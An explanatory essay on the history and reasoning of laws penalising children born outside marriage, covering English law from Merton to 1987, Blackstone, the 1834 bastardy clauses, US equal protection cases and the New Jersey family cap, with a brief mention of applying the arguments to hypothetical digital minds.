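# Abolition of legal penalties on children born outside marriage, and whether its reasoning covers unlicensed digital minds

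## What the law withheld from nonmarital children, and why

A nonmarital child is a child whose parents were not married to each other. For centuries English, American and continental European law gave these children fewer rights than other children, and lawyers called them "illegitimate" or "bastards". A legal disability is the law's denial of a right or capacity to a class of people. Courts and legislatures removed most of the disabilities of nonmarital children during the twentieth century, when such births became common. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, counted 77,400 such births there in 1980, almost 12 per cent of the total, in *Family Law: Illegitimacy* (1982). In the United States the share is now above 40 per cent, according to *Legitimizing Illegitimacy in Constitutional Law* (2022).

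In 1969 Linda Gomez asked a Texas court to order Francisco Perez to support her daughter, Zoraida. The trial judge found that Perez was the girl's biological father and that she needed his support, but awarded her nothing because Texas law did not require a father to support an illegitimate child. Had her parents been married, Perez would have owed her support with or without custody, even after a divorce, and the state could have prosecuted him for failing to pay. A father facing that charge could defend himself by showing that the child was illegitimate. A lawyer for Texas conceded that Zoraida would have been entitled to support had she been legitimate, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Gomez v. Perez* (1973).

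### What a child could lose

The law withheld more than support, and the bar on inheritance lasted longest. William Blackstone, the English jurist, wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that a bastard could be heir to no one and could have no heirs except his own descendants. He also inherited no surname, though he could gain one "by reputation" once people habitually called him by it. Medieval European law went further, and Howlett (1990) recounts in *Illegitimate Children and Military Benefits* that it recognised no tie between a nonmarital child and either parent. Such a child could not sue, testify or hold public office.

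Modern states withheld less, but they still denied nonmarital children some important rights. In Louisiana in the 1960s, a nonmarital child could not sue over the wrongful death of a mother. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), a nonmarital child whose father died at work without having formally acknowledged the child received workers' compensation only if closer dependants had not exhausted it. Under the British Nationality Act 1981, a child could take citizenship from a mother, married or not, or from a married father, but not from an unmarried father. That rule changed only for children born from July 2006.

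The child could also lack a legal parent. In England in 1982, the mother of a nonmarital child held all parental rights alone. The father could obtain custody or access only from a court or, after her death, through her will, and he had no procedure for establishing his paternity without her consent. By then the child could inherit from either parent, but the Law Commission observed that inheritance law in effect treated the child as having no grandparents, brothers or sisters.

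### The legal terms

The common-law label for a nonmarital child was *filius nullius*, Latin for "child of nobody". The law still recognized family ties for some purposes. Blackstone noted that a man could not marry his bastard sister or daughter, and that local justices could make the reputed father pay for the child's keep. The label mattered in inheritance, above all in intestacy, when a person dies without a will. The law then divides the property among the dead person's relatives, and it did not count a nonmarital child as anyone's relative.

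Affiliation means both the legal tie between a child and a parent and the procedure that establishes it. In England, affiliation proceedings were the only statutory way to make an unmarried father pay maintenance. The mother had to apply to the magistrates, usually within three years of the birth, and she needed other evidence to corroborate her testimony.

A parent could sometimes establish parentage by acknowledgment, a formal declaration that the child is theirs, which Belgian law calls recognition. In Louisiana the parent made this declaration before a notary and two witnesses. Parents who could not legally have married each other when the child was conceived, for instance because one already had a spouse, could not acknowledge the child unless they later married.

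Legitimation is an act after birth, usually the parents' marriage, that gives a nonmarital child the status of a marital one. The medieval Church's canon law allowed it, but England did not until a statute of 1926. Legitimation does more than acknowledgment, which identifies the parent but may leave the child's status unchanged. In Louisiana, an acknowledged child shared workers' compensation equally with marital children. But if the father left no will, the child could lose his whole estate to his other relatives, as happened in *Labine v. Vincent* (1971).

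### Three justifications

States defended these rules on three main grounds, all of which the Supreme Court considered in *Trimble v. Gordon* (1977). The case concerned an Illinois statute that let nonmarital children inherit from their mothers but not from fathers who left no will.

One reason for these penalties was to protect marriage, partly by deterring people from having children outside it. Blackstone thought that people marry in part because they want lawful heirs. He argued that couples would have less reason to marry in time if they could legitimate a dozen children by marrying twenty years after their births. Two centuries later, some of the people whom the Law Commission consulted feared instead that equal rights for nonmarital children would blur the line between marriage and other relationships, when many already saw a wedding as mere "paper work".

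These mechanisms are different, and evidence against one may not count against the other. Blackstone's version works only if couples know the law of inheritance and act on it. The later version works through people's general esteem for marriage, so it could affect couples who had never heard of the rule. American judges mostly attacked the simpler version, finding it far-fetched that women would have children outside marriage to collect damages for the children's deaths. Justice John Marshall Harlan disagreed. As Howlett summarises his 1968 dissent, a state could rationally tie compensation to legal rather than biological relationships to promote legitimate families. The Law Commission admitted that it could not confidently rule out an indirect effect on marriage. But it also noted that the wish to spare a child illegitimacy pushed young couples into hurried weddings, and that those marriages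 were especially likely to fail.

Another reason was the difficulty of proving who the father was. Birth usually identifies the mother, but for fathers the common law relied on marriage in place of proof. It presumed that a wife's child was her husband's unless someone could show, for example, that he had been out of the kingdom for more than nine months or was only eight years old. Blackstone wrote that the main purpose of marriage as a civil institution was to make a particular person responsible for the child's care. Without a marriage there was no presumption, and a false claim might surface only after the alleged father, who was best placed to deny it, had died.

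Paternity can be hard to prove, which can justify asking a nonmarital child for better evidence but cannot explain why a child who has that evidence should still lose. Zoraida Gomez had a judge's finding of paternity. In her case, the Supreme Court said that difficulties of proof must not become "an impenetrable barrier". In *Trimble*, it faulted the Illinois courts for overlooking the middle ground between excluding every nonmarital child and trying every claim of paternity individually.

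The remaining justification was the presumed wishes of the dead. Intestacy law is partly a guess at what people would have put in a will. The argument goes that if most fathers would favour their marital family, the statute should do the same. On this view, since a father may disinherit a nonmarital child by will, the state does no wrong by assuming that he meant to. Until Parliament reversed the rule in 1969, English judges made a similar guess about written documents, reading a gift to "children" as a gift to legitimate children only. *Defining family in Cator v Thynn* (Bolger, 2026) describes how family settlements often made the exclusion explicit with phrases such as "lawful issue".

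The Supreme Court answered in *Trimble* that an intestacy statute is an act of the state, whatever the dead man may have wanted. Even if most citizens preferred to exclude their nonmarital children, some would not, and to read one man's failure to make a will as approval of the statute is "sheer fiction". Because many people never write a will, the law has to decide whether to require one from the father who wants to exclude a nonmarital child or from the father who wants to include one. The Court doubted that a state could place the burden of a missing will on nonmarital children, who had so often suffered discrimination. It did not decide whether presumed wishes alone could ever justify such a statute, because it concluded that Illinois had not passed this one for that reason.

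A related argument is that nonmarital children are less likely to live with their fathers or depend on them, so the law may treat marriage as a sign of closeness. The English figures were mixed. Parents had jointly registered 55 per cent of the nonmarital births of 1979, but in a study of children born outside marriage in March 1958, only 41 per cent lived with both natural parents at the age of 11. The generalisation therefore had some truth in it, but it was a poor reason to exclude a child whose dependence a court could check directly. In *Weber*, Louisiana law already required every claimant to have depended on the dead worker.

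### Why the choice of justification decides cases

A court must know a rule's purpose before it can judge whether the rule serves it, and the three grounds fit very different rules. Deterring parents gives no reason to exempt a child whose father is known. If the worry is false claims, a court order or a formal acknowledgment removes it. The wishes of the dead are relevant to inheritance and little else, and have no bearing on the weekly support a living father owes his child.

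A state could therefore lose even when its reason was sound, if that reason didn't fit the rule it was defending. In *Labine*, Louisiana relied largely on its power to decide who owns property after a death, and the Court let the exclusion stand. A year later, in *Weber*, the Court found that a workers' compensation dispute didn't involve that interest and struck the exclusion down. Illinois said that its statute promoted legitimate family relationships, but the statute let nonmarital children inherit from their mothers, and a legislature trying to discourage births outside marriage would have been unlikely to exempt one of the two parents.

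### How courts test the reasons

The American cases rest on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying any person "the equal protection of the laws". Almost every statute treats some people differently from others, so the clause cannot forbid all distinctions. Judges assess how good the state's reason is and how closely the distinction fits it, using one of three levels of strictness.

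Under rational basis review, the most lenient standard, the distinction need only be rationally related to a legitimate purpose. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must be substantially related to an important government interest. Under strict scrutiny, which courts apply to distinctions of race or national origin and to those affecting fundamental rights, it must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

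The Supreme Court took twenty years to decide how strictly to review laws that burden nonmarital children. In 1976 it declined to apply strict scrutiny, reasoning that illegitimacy is not visible as race and sex are, and that women and Black Americans had suffered far worse discrimination. It settled on intermediate scrutiny in *Clark v. Jeter* (1988). According to the encyclopedia entry *Nonmarital Children*, the justices unanimously struck down Pennsylvania's six-year limit on paternity suits in that case. A time limit is at least a rational precaution against false claims, because evidence fades, but intermediate scrutiny requires the state to show that the particular limit substantially serves that purpose.

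Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Trimble*, thought that in cases that did not involve race or national origin, the Court was engaged in "endless tinkering with legislative judgments" without any central principle.

European cases start from the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life. Article 14 requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, religion or "birth". Article 14 applies only to matters that another article covers, so a nonmarital child who complains about inheritance must first show that the complaint concerns something like family life. The state must then give an objective and reasonable justification for the difference in treatment. The American Equal Protection Clause has no such first step, but it also lists no suspect grounds, so the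 justices had to decide for themselves how closely to scrutinize laws that treat people differently because they were born outside marriage.

### Two arguments against the penalties

In *Weber* the Supreme Court condemned penalties on nonmarital children on two separate grounds. It called them unjust because legal burdens should follow a person's own wrongdoing, and no child is responsible for being born. It also called them ineffectual because penalising the child does not deter the parent.

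The responsibility argument is a moral one, so no statistic about births could refute it. Even if disinheriting children deterred their parents very well, the children would be just as blameless. The argument has become a rule in American law. Smith (2013), in *Equal Protection for Children of Same-Sex Parents*, describes it as well settled that government may not treat nonmarital children worse out of moral disdain for their parents' relationship. A person can still accept the principle and think that something outweighs it, as Blackstone did. He called almost any other disability on the "innocent offspring" of their parents' crimes "odious, unjust, and cruel to the last degree", but in the same sentence he kept the bar on inheritance because he thought public policy required it.

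The ineffectiveness argument is an empirical claim about behaviour, and it may be true of some penalties but not others. The Law Commission cited the legal scholar Harry Krause's comparison of Norway and Sweden in 1960. Norway, after two generations of legal equality, had a nonmarital birth rate under 5 per cent, while Sweden, with much more discriminatory laws, had a rate of 11.2 per cent. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot settle the question, but it is evidence against a simple link between equal rights and more births outside marriage.

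Either argument can hold even if the other fails. The Law Commission conceded that reform might weaken marriage but recommended it anyway, because the possible harm was speculative and the injustice to the children was certain. Conversely, a fine on an unmarried father might not change his conduct, but it would fall on someone responsible for it. Neither argument applies to a rule that only requires reasonable proof of paternity, since such a rule need not penalise anyone.

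The two arguments are not limited to marriage, and they can be applied to the hypothetical case of unlicensed digital minds. A digital mind is a computer system with morally relevant mental states, such as the capacity for welfare, though it is disputed whether any exist. An unlicensed digital mind would be one that somebody created in breach of a rule requiring permission or set-aside resources.

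## England from the thirteenth century to 1987: the child of nobody

For centuries, English law did not let a couple legitimate their child by marrying after the birth, which put it at odds with Church law. In 1172 Pope Alexander III wrote to the Bishop of Exeter that marriage could make a couple's existing children legitimate. Matthews shows in *Illegitimacy and English Landed Society c.1285-c.1500* how the two rules conflicted in lawsuits over land.

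### The refusal at Merton

Only the king's courts could decide who inherited land, but questions of legitimacy belonged to the Church. When one side in a lawsuit called the other a bastard, the judges therefore put the question to the bishop. In the late twelfth century bishops cooperated by reporting whether the birth came before or after the wedding, and the judges then applied their own rule. An agreement of 1234 confirmed this procedure.

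A year later Robert Grosseteste became Bishop of Lincoln and refused to answer a question in that form, because his answer would help disinherit someone the Church considered legitimate. The king's court summoned him in October 1235. He wrote at length to the chief justice, William of Ralegh, calling the English rule wicked and contrary to natural and divine law.

The bishops took the dispute to the great council at Merton, in Surrey, in January 1236. (Its statute is usually dated 1235 because the English year then began in March.) *Bracton*, the leading English legal treatise of the thirteenth century, records the exchange, and Harvard Law School Library's *Bracton Online* gives a translation. The bishops asked the king and the magnates to agree that children born before their parents married should be as legitimate in every respect as those born after. All the earls and barons answered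 "with one voice" that they did not wish to change the laws of England. The only reason they gave was that people had used and approved those laws until then.

Other parts of the British Isles had different customs. Nonmarital children could inherit in Wales until an English statute of 1284, and in Ireland until the early seventeenth century, according to *Illegitimacy* (1974), a draft paper on reforming Alberta's law that draws on a 1911 history by the English legal writer Wilfrid Hooper. Some of England's colonies kept the barons' answer as part of their own law. *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912) still printed it, although Maryland had abandoned the rule in 1786, when its legislature let a couple legitimate their child by marrying if the father acknowledged the child.

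The refusal did not end the confusion in England. Judges now tried to have juries, not bishops, decide the question of birth before marriage. But if a litigant alleged bastardy only in general terms, the case could still go to the bishop, who applied the Church's rule. The same person could therefore be legitimate or illegitimate depending on how a lawyer worded the claim. Matthews counted 92 printed bastardy cases from the reigns of Edward I to Richard II, and in 17 of them someone alleged a birth before the wedding.

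### No one's child, or no one's heir

Taken literally, *filius nullius* overstates what a nonmarital child lost in medieval England. Hooper preferred *heres nullius*, "no one's heir", because the bar on inheritance was the main disability. The child could otherwise grow up to buy and own property like anyone else, and Hooper called him "a worthy and law-worthy man". Bastardy mattered when somebody claimed an inheritance, but Matthews notes that it was not a "status or condition" at common law.

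Hooper's phrase leaves out that a nonmarital child needed a special dispensation to become a priest and that most trade guilds would not admit him. It may also understate the loss. Landowners then had much less freedom to give land away than they have now, so most of a family's wealth passed by inheritance.

The law did not simply follow biology, either. A judge in the reign of Edward I recalled a man who came home after three years overseas to find that his wife had a baby less than a month old. The jurors said openly that the girl was not his daughter. The court still gave the girl his land, because he might have come back secretly one night. If a man had a child with a woman he had not married, that child would have received nothing, even if he was undoubtedly the father.

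The label helped in one situation, when a lord claimed a man as his villein, an unfree tenant who belonged to him. To recover a runaway, the lord had to bring the man's unfree relatives to court as proof. In 1326 a lord produced three relatives of Richard Lachebere, who replied that he was a bastard and therefore free. Justice John Stonor explained that a bastard was estranged "from every blood", so no relative's blood could prove him a villein (Legal History Miscellany, *All Bastards are Free*, 2025).

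Thirteenth-century treatises had said that an unfree woman's nonmarital child was unfree like her. Legal History Miscellany suggests that the rule changed to treat these children as free because only the mother could say who the father was, and judges did not want to rely on a woman's word. A defendant had already relied on the new rule in 1280 in an argument about one of his relatives, so the rule was older than Lachebere's case.

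Rich families could also work around the bar. John of Gaunt, a son of Edward III, had four children with Katherine Swynford while he was married to someone else. After he married her in 1396, Parliament legitimated the children, and one of them became a cardinal. Sir Roger Swillington, a man of lower rank, settled his estates in 1413 and put his illegitimate half-brother, Thomas Hopton, and Hopton's sons far down the line of succession. Everyone ahead of them died within 17 years, and Thomas's son John received land worth about £300 a year.

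Matthews concludes that illegitimacy was mainly a legal rather than a social disability. Her evidence comes from landowners, who could pay lawyers to draft such settlements, and contains little about the poor. It does show the bar did most harm to children whose fathers made no arrangements, either because they did not care or died too soon.

Later courts applied the maxim well beyond inheritance. They read "child" in a statute to mean a marital child unless the text showed otherwise, as Louisiana's courts still did before *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968). The Court of Chancery could normally repair a technical defect in a deed that benefited the maker's child, but it refused to do so for a nonmarital child. A father's legacy to a young marital child earned interest for the child's upkeep from the day he died, but a nonmarital child got this interest only if the will clearly provided for it.

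Occasionally the same logic worked in the child's favour. Courts presumed that a father did not mean to give a marital child the same portion twice, so a lifetime gift could cancel a legacy. They did not presume this about gifts to a stranger, and because the law treated a nonmarital child as a stranger, the child could sometimes keep both.

### The parish and its money

Although the common law held that the child had no father, Parliament wanted fathers to pay for their children's support. Each parish had to support its own poor, including nonmarital children whose parents did not keep them. An Act of 1576 let two justices of the peace order the mother or the reputed father to pay a weekly sum for the child. A parent who disobeyed went to gaol unless they found someone to guarantee the payments. The justices could also punish both parents.

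An Act of 1610 was harsher on mothers. It sent a "lewd woman" who had a bastard to the house of correction for a year of punishment and labour. If she offended again, she stayed there until she could find people to guarantee her good behaviour. This could mean life imprisonment for a woman with no one to vouch for her, according to *Bastardy*, a chapter of the royal commission's 1834 report on the poor laws, which quotes both Acts. Parliament reduced the penalty in 1810 to between six weeks and a year.

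Both Acts used religious language. The first called such births an offence against God's law and man's law, and the second referred to the dishonour to God. But their practical concern was mostly money. The preamble of 1576 cited the burden on the parish and said that these children were taking relief from the "true poor". The 1610 penalty applied only if the child might become "chargeable to the parish", so a woman who could afford to raise her child committed no offence under the Act.

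Eighteenth-century procedure followed the same priorities. If an unmarried pregnant woman swore on oath that a man was the father, a justice had him arrested, and he could stay out of gaol by guaranteeing to cover the parish's expense of supporting the child. The justices released him if the woman miscarried, died or married someone else before the birth.

Legislators evidently wanted to punish the mother as well as save money, since locking her up for a year saved the parish nothing in the short run, when she could not earn a living or look after her child. But they reserved the punishment for the poor. The Alberta paper similarly concludes that the poor laws recognised the tie between parent and child more to spare the parish expense than to help the child.

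A child born in marriage could claim poor relief from the father's parish, but a child born outside marriage had to claim it from the parish of birth. Parish officers therefore had a reason to get an unmarried pregnant woman across the boundary before she went into labour. If they removed her illegally, the law assigned the child to their own parish.

Still, these Acts were the first large exception to *filius nullius*. Once parents had a duty to maintain the child, judges began to give them a matching right to custody. In 1883 a court upheld a mother's claim to her child against strangers because of their natural relationship. Parliament had already rewritten the poor law in 1834 to put most of the cost on the mother.

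### Was Blackstone consistent?

The Merton rule was more than five hundred years old when Blackstone described both bodies of law. The barons had given no argument for it, so he supplied some. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, he condemned every legal penalty on children born outside marriage except the bar on inheritance, which he said "civil policy renders necessary".

Blackstone had a consistent way to exempt maintenance from the principle that a nonmarital child was the child of nobody. He thought that such a child was not a child for "civil purposes", such as inheritance, but that maintenance was one of the "ties of nature", which the law could not so easily dissolve. He therefore criticised Roman law, which denied maintenance to some of these children and barred some from even receiving gifts from their parents. On his account, English law withheld a benefit that the state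 had created and left the child's natural claims alone.

The weak point is the word "necessary". Besides his claim that easy legitimation would discourage marriage, he gave three reasons for the Merton rule:

- A wedding date is easy to check, while it is hard to prove that a child born years earlier had the same father.
- If a later marriage could legitimate a child, the parents could choose whether and when to do it, which invited fraud and favouritism.
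- A man might reach forty before his parents married, too late for the marriage to protect him as an infant.

The first reason is the best, but it doesn't explain why the child couldn't inherit from the mother either. The second shows that parents might abuse the power to legitimate, which is a reason to regulate it. The third is odd, because refusing to legitimate a man at forty does no more for the infant he once was than his parents' late marriage does.

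The remaining justification is that the rule encouraged marriage, and on this Blackstone came close to contradicting himself. The rule was supposed to influence parents through what their child would lose, yet he had called the child innocent. He also thought parents should be free to make gifts to their nonmarital children. A father who cared about his child's future could therefore provide for the child without marrying, and the rule gave an indifferent father little reason to marry. Blackstone's position is consistent only if the rule was necessary, which he did not show.

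He also made the rest of the law sound milder than it was. He wrote that inheritance and an obsolete bar on Church office were the only distinctions between a bastard and another man, but he had explained on the same page that a bastard belonged to a different parish because "he hath no father".

### How Parliament removed the bar

Parliament reversed the barons' decision in the Legitimacy Act 1926, almost 700 years after Merton. From January 1927, a couple's marriage legitimated the children they already had if the father was domiciled in England or Wales. A legitimated child could then inherit like a child born within marriage from anyone who died after the wedding.

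The Act excluded a child if either parent was married to someone else when the child was born. Medieval canon lawyers had made a similar exception, so Parliament had finally adopted the bishops' rule along with one of its harshest limits. The children of two equally devoted couples could be treated differently because one father's divorce came through a week before the birth and the other's a week after. The Legitimacy Act 1959 removed the exclusion.

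For children whose parents never married each other, change came more slowly. The 1926 Act gave them a limited right to inherit from their mothers, and the Family Law Reform Act 1969 extended this to fathers and removed the preference for marital children. The Family Law Reform Act 1987 dealt with the gap that the Law Commission had pointed out in 1982, the child's lack of any legal tie to grandparents, brothers and sisters. If a relative died without a will, the child's rights depended on the date of death:

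| Date of death | Mother's estate | Father's estate | Estates of grandparents, brothers and sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1927 | None | None | None |
| 1927 to 1969 | A marital child's share, but only if she left no marital descendants | None | None |
| 1970 to 3 April 1988 | Same as a marital child | Same as a marital child | None |
| From 4 April 1988 | Same as a marital child | Same as a marital child | Same as a marital relative |

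The 1969 Act also addressed the old worry about unknown claimants by letting the people administering an estate distribute it without first searching for nonmarital children. A child who turned up later could still try to recover the property from the relatives who had received it. The Act also let courts direct blood tests to help settle paternity disputes. The 1987 Act withdrew the protection for administrators, who then had to look for nonmarital relatives as they would for any others.

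The 1987 Act also set a general principle for reading legal documents, that words for family relationships should apply whether or not anyone's parents had married each other, unless a contrary intention appeared. This reversed the habit of reading "child" as "marital child", but did not change the meaning of wills and trusts made before the reforms. The phrases that Bolger describes, such as "lawful issue", could therefore still exclude people under an old family settlement.

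*Illegitimacy (re Succession)* (2022) overstates the 1987 Act's effect when it describes the Act as removing all legal distinctions between children born inside and outside marriage. A nonmarital son still could not inherit his father's peerage. His parents' later marriage would not normally help, because the Legitimacy Act 1976 did not change succession to titles. An unmarried father still had no automatic parental rights, although the 1987 Act let him ask a court for them. Children born before July 2006 still could not take citizenship from an unmarried father.

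## Did the penalties deter parents? The 1834 bastardy clauses and the New Jersey family cap

Blackstone defended the bar on inheritance by its effect on parents, while the U.S. Supreme Court in *Weber* called such penalties ineffectual. The bar's effect on parents is almost impossible to test, because nobody counted births nationally for most of its history.

Two other policies give a better test of deterrence. In 1834 Parliament moved the cost of a nonmarital child from the father to the mother, and in 1992 New Jersey stopped raising a mother's welfare payment when she had another child. Supporters of both expected fewer births. Both cut the money available for the child from infancy. Parents can foresee that loss more easily than a lost inheritance decades later, so these penalties should be more likely to deter them.

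### The theory behind the 1834 clauses

By the 1830s magistrates' orders required fathers to pay two or three shillings a week on average. According to *Bastardy*, the parish almost always paid the mother that sum whether or not it could collect from the father, and it recovered less than half. At Totnes in Devon an unmarried mother could get up to 2s. 6d. a week for a child, while a widow with a marital child never got more than 1s. 6d. A magistrates' clerk in Norfolk described a woman who drew 14 shillings a week for seven children, four or five shillings more than a widow with seven would have received.

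The royal commissioners concluded that the law rewarded women for having children outside marriage. They thought it also led to bad marriages, because when a pregnant woman named a man as the father, he had to make weekly payments, marry her or go to gaol. Their witnesses were mostly magistrates, clergymen and parish officers, and the mothers appear mainly in these men's anecdotes.

The Poor Law Commissioners proposed repealing every Act that made the father pay or punished him. The mother would have to support the child, with help from her parents if she could not manage. Any relief for the child would count as relief to her, and she would receive it in the workhouse, but she would no longer be sent to prison. The Commissioners predicted that once a nonmarital child was both a burden and a disgrace, such births would become as rare as they were among families too well off for parish relief,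 or among all classes in Ireland.

The commissioners also argued that penalties were ineffective, but only for men. They wrote that the purpose of law was to prevent, not to punish, and that punishing the father prevented nothing. They thought it even did harm, because a woman who expected the parish to make him pay or marry her had less reason to refuse him. They assumed the opposite about women, that a higher cost would change their conduct. When critics warned that mothers might kill babies they could not afford, the commissioners replied that hardly any mother had ever killed a child to save the expense of feeding it. That may be true, but then it is odd to assume that the same expense would deter women from conceiving.

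They did have some evidence from local trials. Cookham in Berkshire, which had 3,337 people, cut what it paid to mothers, and the number of nonmarital children there fell from 26 in 1822 to five a decade later. Boston and Salem also made mothers bear the expense. In 1826, officials dealt with ten cases in Boston and two in Salem, compared with 272 in Philadelphia.

The American figures include only children known to officials, and a mother has little reason to approach officials who will give her nothing. A harsh English parish could also drive pregnant women into the next one. At Machynlleth in Wales, an overseer announced in 1823 that he would punish every unmarried mother. The parish had no cases in the two years after he left office and one in the third, before the number gradually returned to its old level. If he did deter anyone, the effect wore off within a few years.

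### What happened after 1834

The proposal met strong opposition. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, an MP named Miles complained in the Commons that the clauses made the woman the seducer and the man the seduced. Lord Wharncliffe defended them in the Lords as a deterrent. He believed, according to Hansard, that putting the whole burden on the woman was the best way to end the problem.

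*Bastardy and the new poor law* (Rodgers, 1986) describes the compromise that the government accepted. The Act abolished the mother's claim against the father, but a parish that had maintained the child could still sue him for the cost. These cases now went to the quarter sessions, a higher and more public court. The Earl of Radnor complained in 1835 that the number of cases had risen from 268 at one session to 335 at the next (Hansard).

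Nobody knows exactly how the number of nonmarital births changed, because civil registration began only in 1837. For earlier years, historians depend on church registers, which missed many nonmarital children. John Rickman, who ran the 1831 census, attributed the gaps to clergymen who failed to note a child's status, Dissenters who baptised their children elsewhere or not at all, and infants who died before baptism.

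Springhill History, a local history website, reports that the nonmarital share of births peaked in the 1820s, dipped, then rose from the 1830s to the middle of the century. It is a thin source for an important point, but official counts are consistent with it. Vision of Britain's *Births by legitimacy* gives 40,306 nonmarital births in England and Wales in 1850, or 6.8 per cent of all births. Hachette Learning's *Births outside of wedlock* puts the highest share before the 1960s at 7 per cent, excluding brief jumps at the end of the world wars. The share in 1850, sixteen years after the Act, was therefore close to that peak.

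The commissioners' prediction therefore failed, but the clauses may still have deterred some parents, since the share might have risen further without them. The Spectator remarked in 1846 that officials had applied the workhouse rule, part of the wider reform, very imperfectly. By then the mother could also sue the father again.

There is also reason to expect a weak effect, because many of the parents may have planned to marry. The historian Peter Laslett tried to explain an earlier rise in nonmarital births with a theory he called courtship intensity (summarised by Campop, a group of Cambridge population historians, 2024). He argued that when the economy was good, couples expected to marry soon, so they courted and began having sex earlier. The same proportion of promised weddings fell through, so more women had children without a husband.

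On this account, many of these mothers had expected to marry. A woman at Northfleet in Kent told one of the commission's witnesses about a pregnant neighbour, saying that if she "did not do as other girls do, she would never get a husband". A penalty on unmarried mothers does little to deter a woman who thinks she is about to marry, though it might make her choose the man more carefully.

Parliament changed its mind for reasons other than birth figures. Rodgers writes that by 1838 a series of official reports had recommended reconsidering the law, but the government made only a token amendment. In 1844, after a wave of rural protest in Wales known as the Rebecca Riots, a new Act restored the mother's right to sue.

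Nutt (2010), in *Illegitimacy, paternal financial responsibility, and the 1834 Poor Law Commission Report*, argues that the commissioners misrepresented the old system. Replies to their own questionnaires showed that parishes could collect effectively from fathers. If so, the commissioners could have recommended improving collection, which would have put the cost on someone responsible for the birth without taking anything from the child.

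The nonmarital share of births later fell, to 6.4 per cent in 1860 and about 5 per cent by 1910, although the law had not become harsher. Mothers had a better claim on fathers than in the ten years after 1834, and the child was still excluded from inheritance. *Illegitimate fertility decline in England, 1851-1911* attributes much of the fall to rising working-class prosperity, though contraception and the decline of farm work may also have contributed. This fits poorly with Laslett's theory that good times bring more such births. Perhaps prosperity also let more couples go through with the wedding. Either way, economic conditions seem to have mattered more than the penalties.

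### The New Jersey experiment

Until 1996 the main American cash welfare programme was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which normally paid a family more when a child was born. From October 1992 New Jersey refused the increase if the mother had conceived the child while on benefits, a rule known as a family cap. Falk and Devere put the loss at $102 a month for a second child and $64 for each later one in *Analysis of Evaluations of the New Jersey Family Development Program*. The child still received public health insurance, and the family's food stamps increased. The cap also covered married parents, so it did not single out nonmarital children, but single mothers headed most families on welfare.

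According to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, Governor James Florio declared the cap a success two months after it began, citing a 16 per cent fall in births among welfare recipients. Every child born in those two months had been conceived before the cap took effect.

The federal government had allowed the policy only if the state tested it in a randomised experiment. Officials assigned some women to the new rules and others to a control group under the old ones, and researchers at Rutgers University compared the two groups until the end of 1996. Because publicity about the cap might influence the control group, the researchers also compared welfare recipients across the state before and after the change.

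Their estimates varied widely, especially between the draft and final versions of the before-and-after study. The Center for Law and Social Policy's *NJ Family Cap Evaluation* (1999) attributes that change to slightly different assumptions. Rossi reports the final results in *New Jersey's Family Development Program*.

| Analysis | Births | Abortions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, interim report | Nearly the same fall in both groups | No difference |
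| Before-and-after study, draft | 140 fewer a year | 240 more a year |
| Experiment, final report | Fewer among new applicants; a relative fall over time among existing recipients | More among new applicants only |
| Before-and-after study, final report | 11,316 to 15,158 fewer over about four years | 1,216 to 2,064 more over the same period |

The Los Angeles Times' *Welfare Cap Cuts Births, Study Says* (1998) reported the final version's main figures as 14,000 fewer births and about 1,400 more abortions. That is about 3,500 fewer births a year, 25 times the draft estimate. The extra abortions equalled only about a tenth of the fall in births, whereas in the draft they exceeded it. The draft therefore implies that the cap worked mainly by leading pregnant women to have abortions, while the final version implies that most of the women avoided pregnancy.

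### Did the women know which rules applied to them?

Rossi's main objection was that many women did not know whether the cap applied to them. In a survey, 55 per cent of the control group said nobody had told them they were in it. Although everyone in the control group was entitled to more cash if they had another baby, only 7 per cent expected it, compared with 4 per cent of the capped group. If both groups believed the cap applied to them, both would have responded to it, and the experiment could have missed a real effect.

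Counting births from welfare records could also have exaggerated the effect. A capped mother had less reason to report a baby who would bring her no extra money, and the records missed births to women who had left welfare. Rossi added that the researchers had counted the same woman once for each quarter she was enrolled, without allowing for how her circumstances in one quarter affect the next. This can make a chance difference look statistically significant.

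In *The Evaluators Reply*, Camasso, Harvey and colleagues answered the statistical point well by repeating the analysis with a correction for the repeated observations, which hardly changed the main results. They also noted that only 41 per cent of the women had answered the survey, and that their own two research designs had produced results in the same direction.

Their reply is less convincing on the women's confusion. The survey's low response rate weakens the evidence that the women misunderstood the rules, but it does not show that they understood them. The agreement between the two designs also proves little, because the before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of the cap from the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Rossi concluded, "We simply do not know".

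Camasso (2004), in *Isolating the Family Cap Effect on Fertility Behavior*, re-examined the experiment using data on 2,100 women. He found that the cap reduced births and increased abortions and contraceptive use, but only among some of the women. The economist Melissa Kearney studied family caps across the country and ruled out a fall in births of more than 4 per cent among unmarried white teenagers and unmarried white high-school graduates, but not a smaller one.

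GAO's *Welfare Reform* (2001), a review by Congress's auditors, found that 23 states had adopted some form of the cap. In 20 of those states, the cap reduced payments to about 108,000 families in an average month, typically by a fifth. GAO examined five studies of the cap's effect on births outside marriage and found none conclusive. The effect was hard to isolate because states had introduced caps alongside other welfare reforms, and teenage birth rates had started falling nationally before any cap existed. The strongest study measured nonmarital births as a share of all births, which can fall if married couples have more children. GAO found no studies of the cap's effect on poverty.

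### Why the courts upheld the cap

Mothers on welfare argued in court that the cap punished children for their parents' conduct. A federal judge rejected the claim in *C.K. v. Shalala* (1995), and an appeals court affirmed his decision the next year. The judge compared a capped family to a working family, whose wages do not rise when a baby arrives, and reasoned that the new child could still share the household's grant. New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Sojourner A. v. New Jersey Department of Human Services* (2003).

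The comparison with working families has some force, since the state was refusing to pay more, not taking away something the child already had. But the grant was meant to cover basic needs, and a family that divides the same sum among more people has less for each child. The federal judge applied rational basis review, which did not require New Jersey to prove that the cap reduced births, so the cap could survive despite its uncertain results. The legislature repealed it in 2020.

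### Why the long rise does not settle the question

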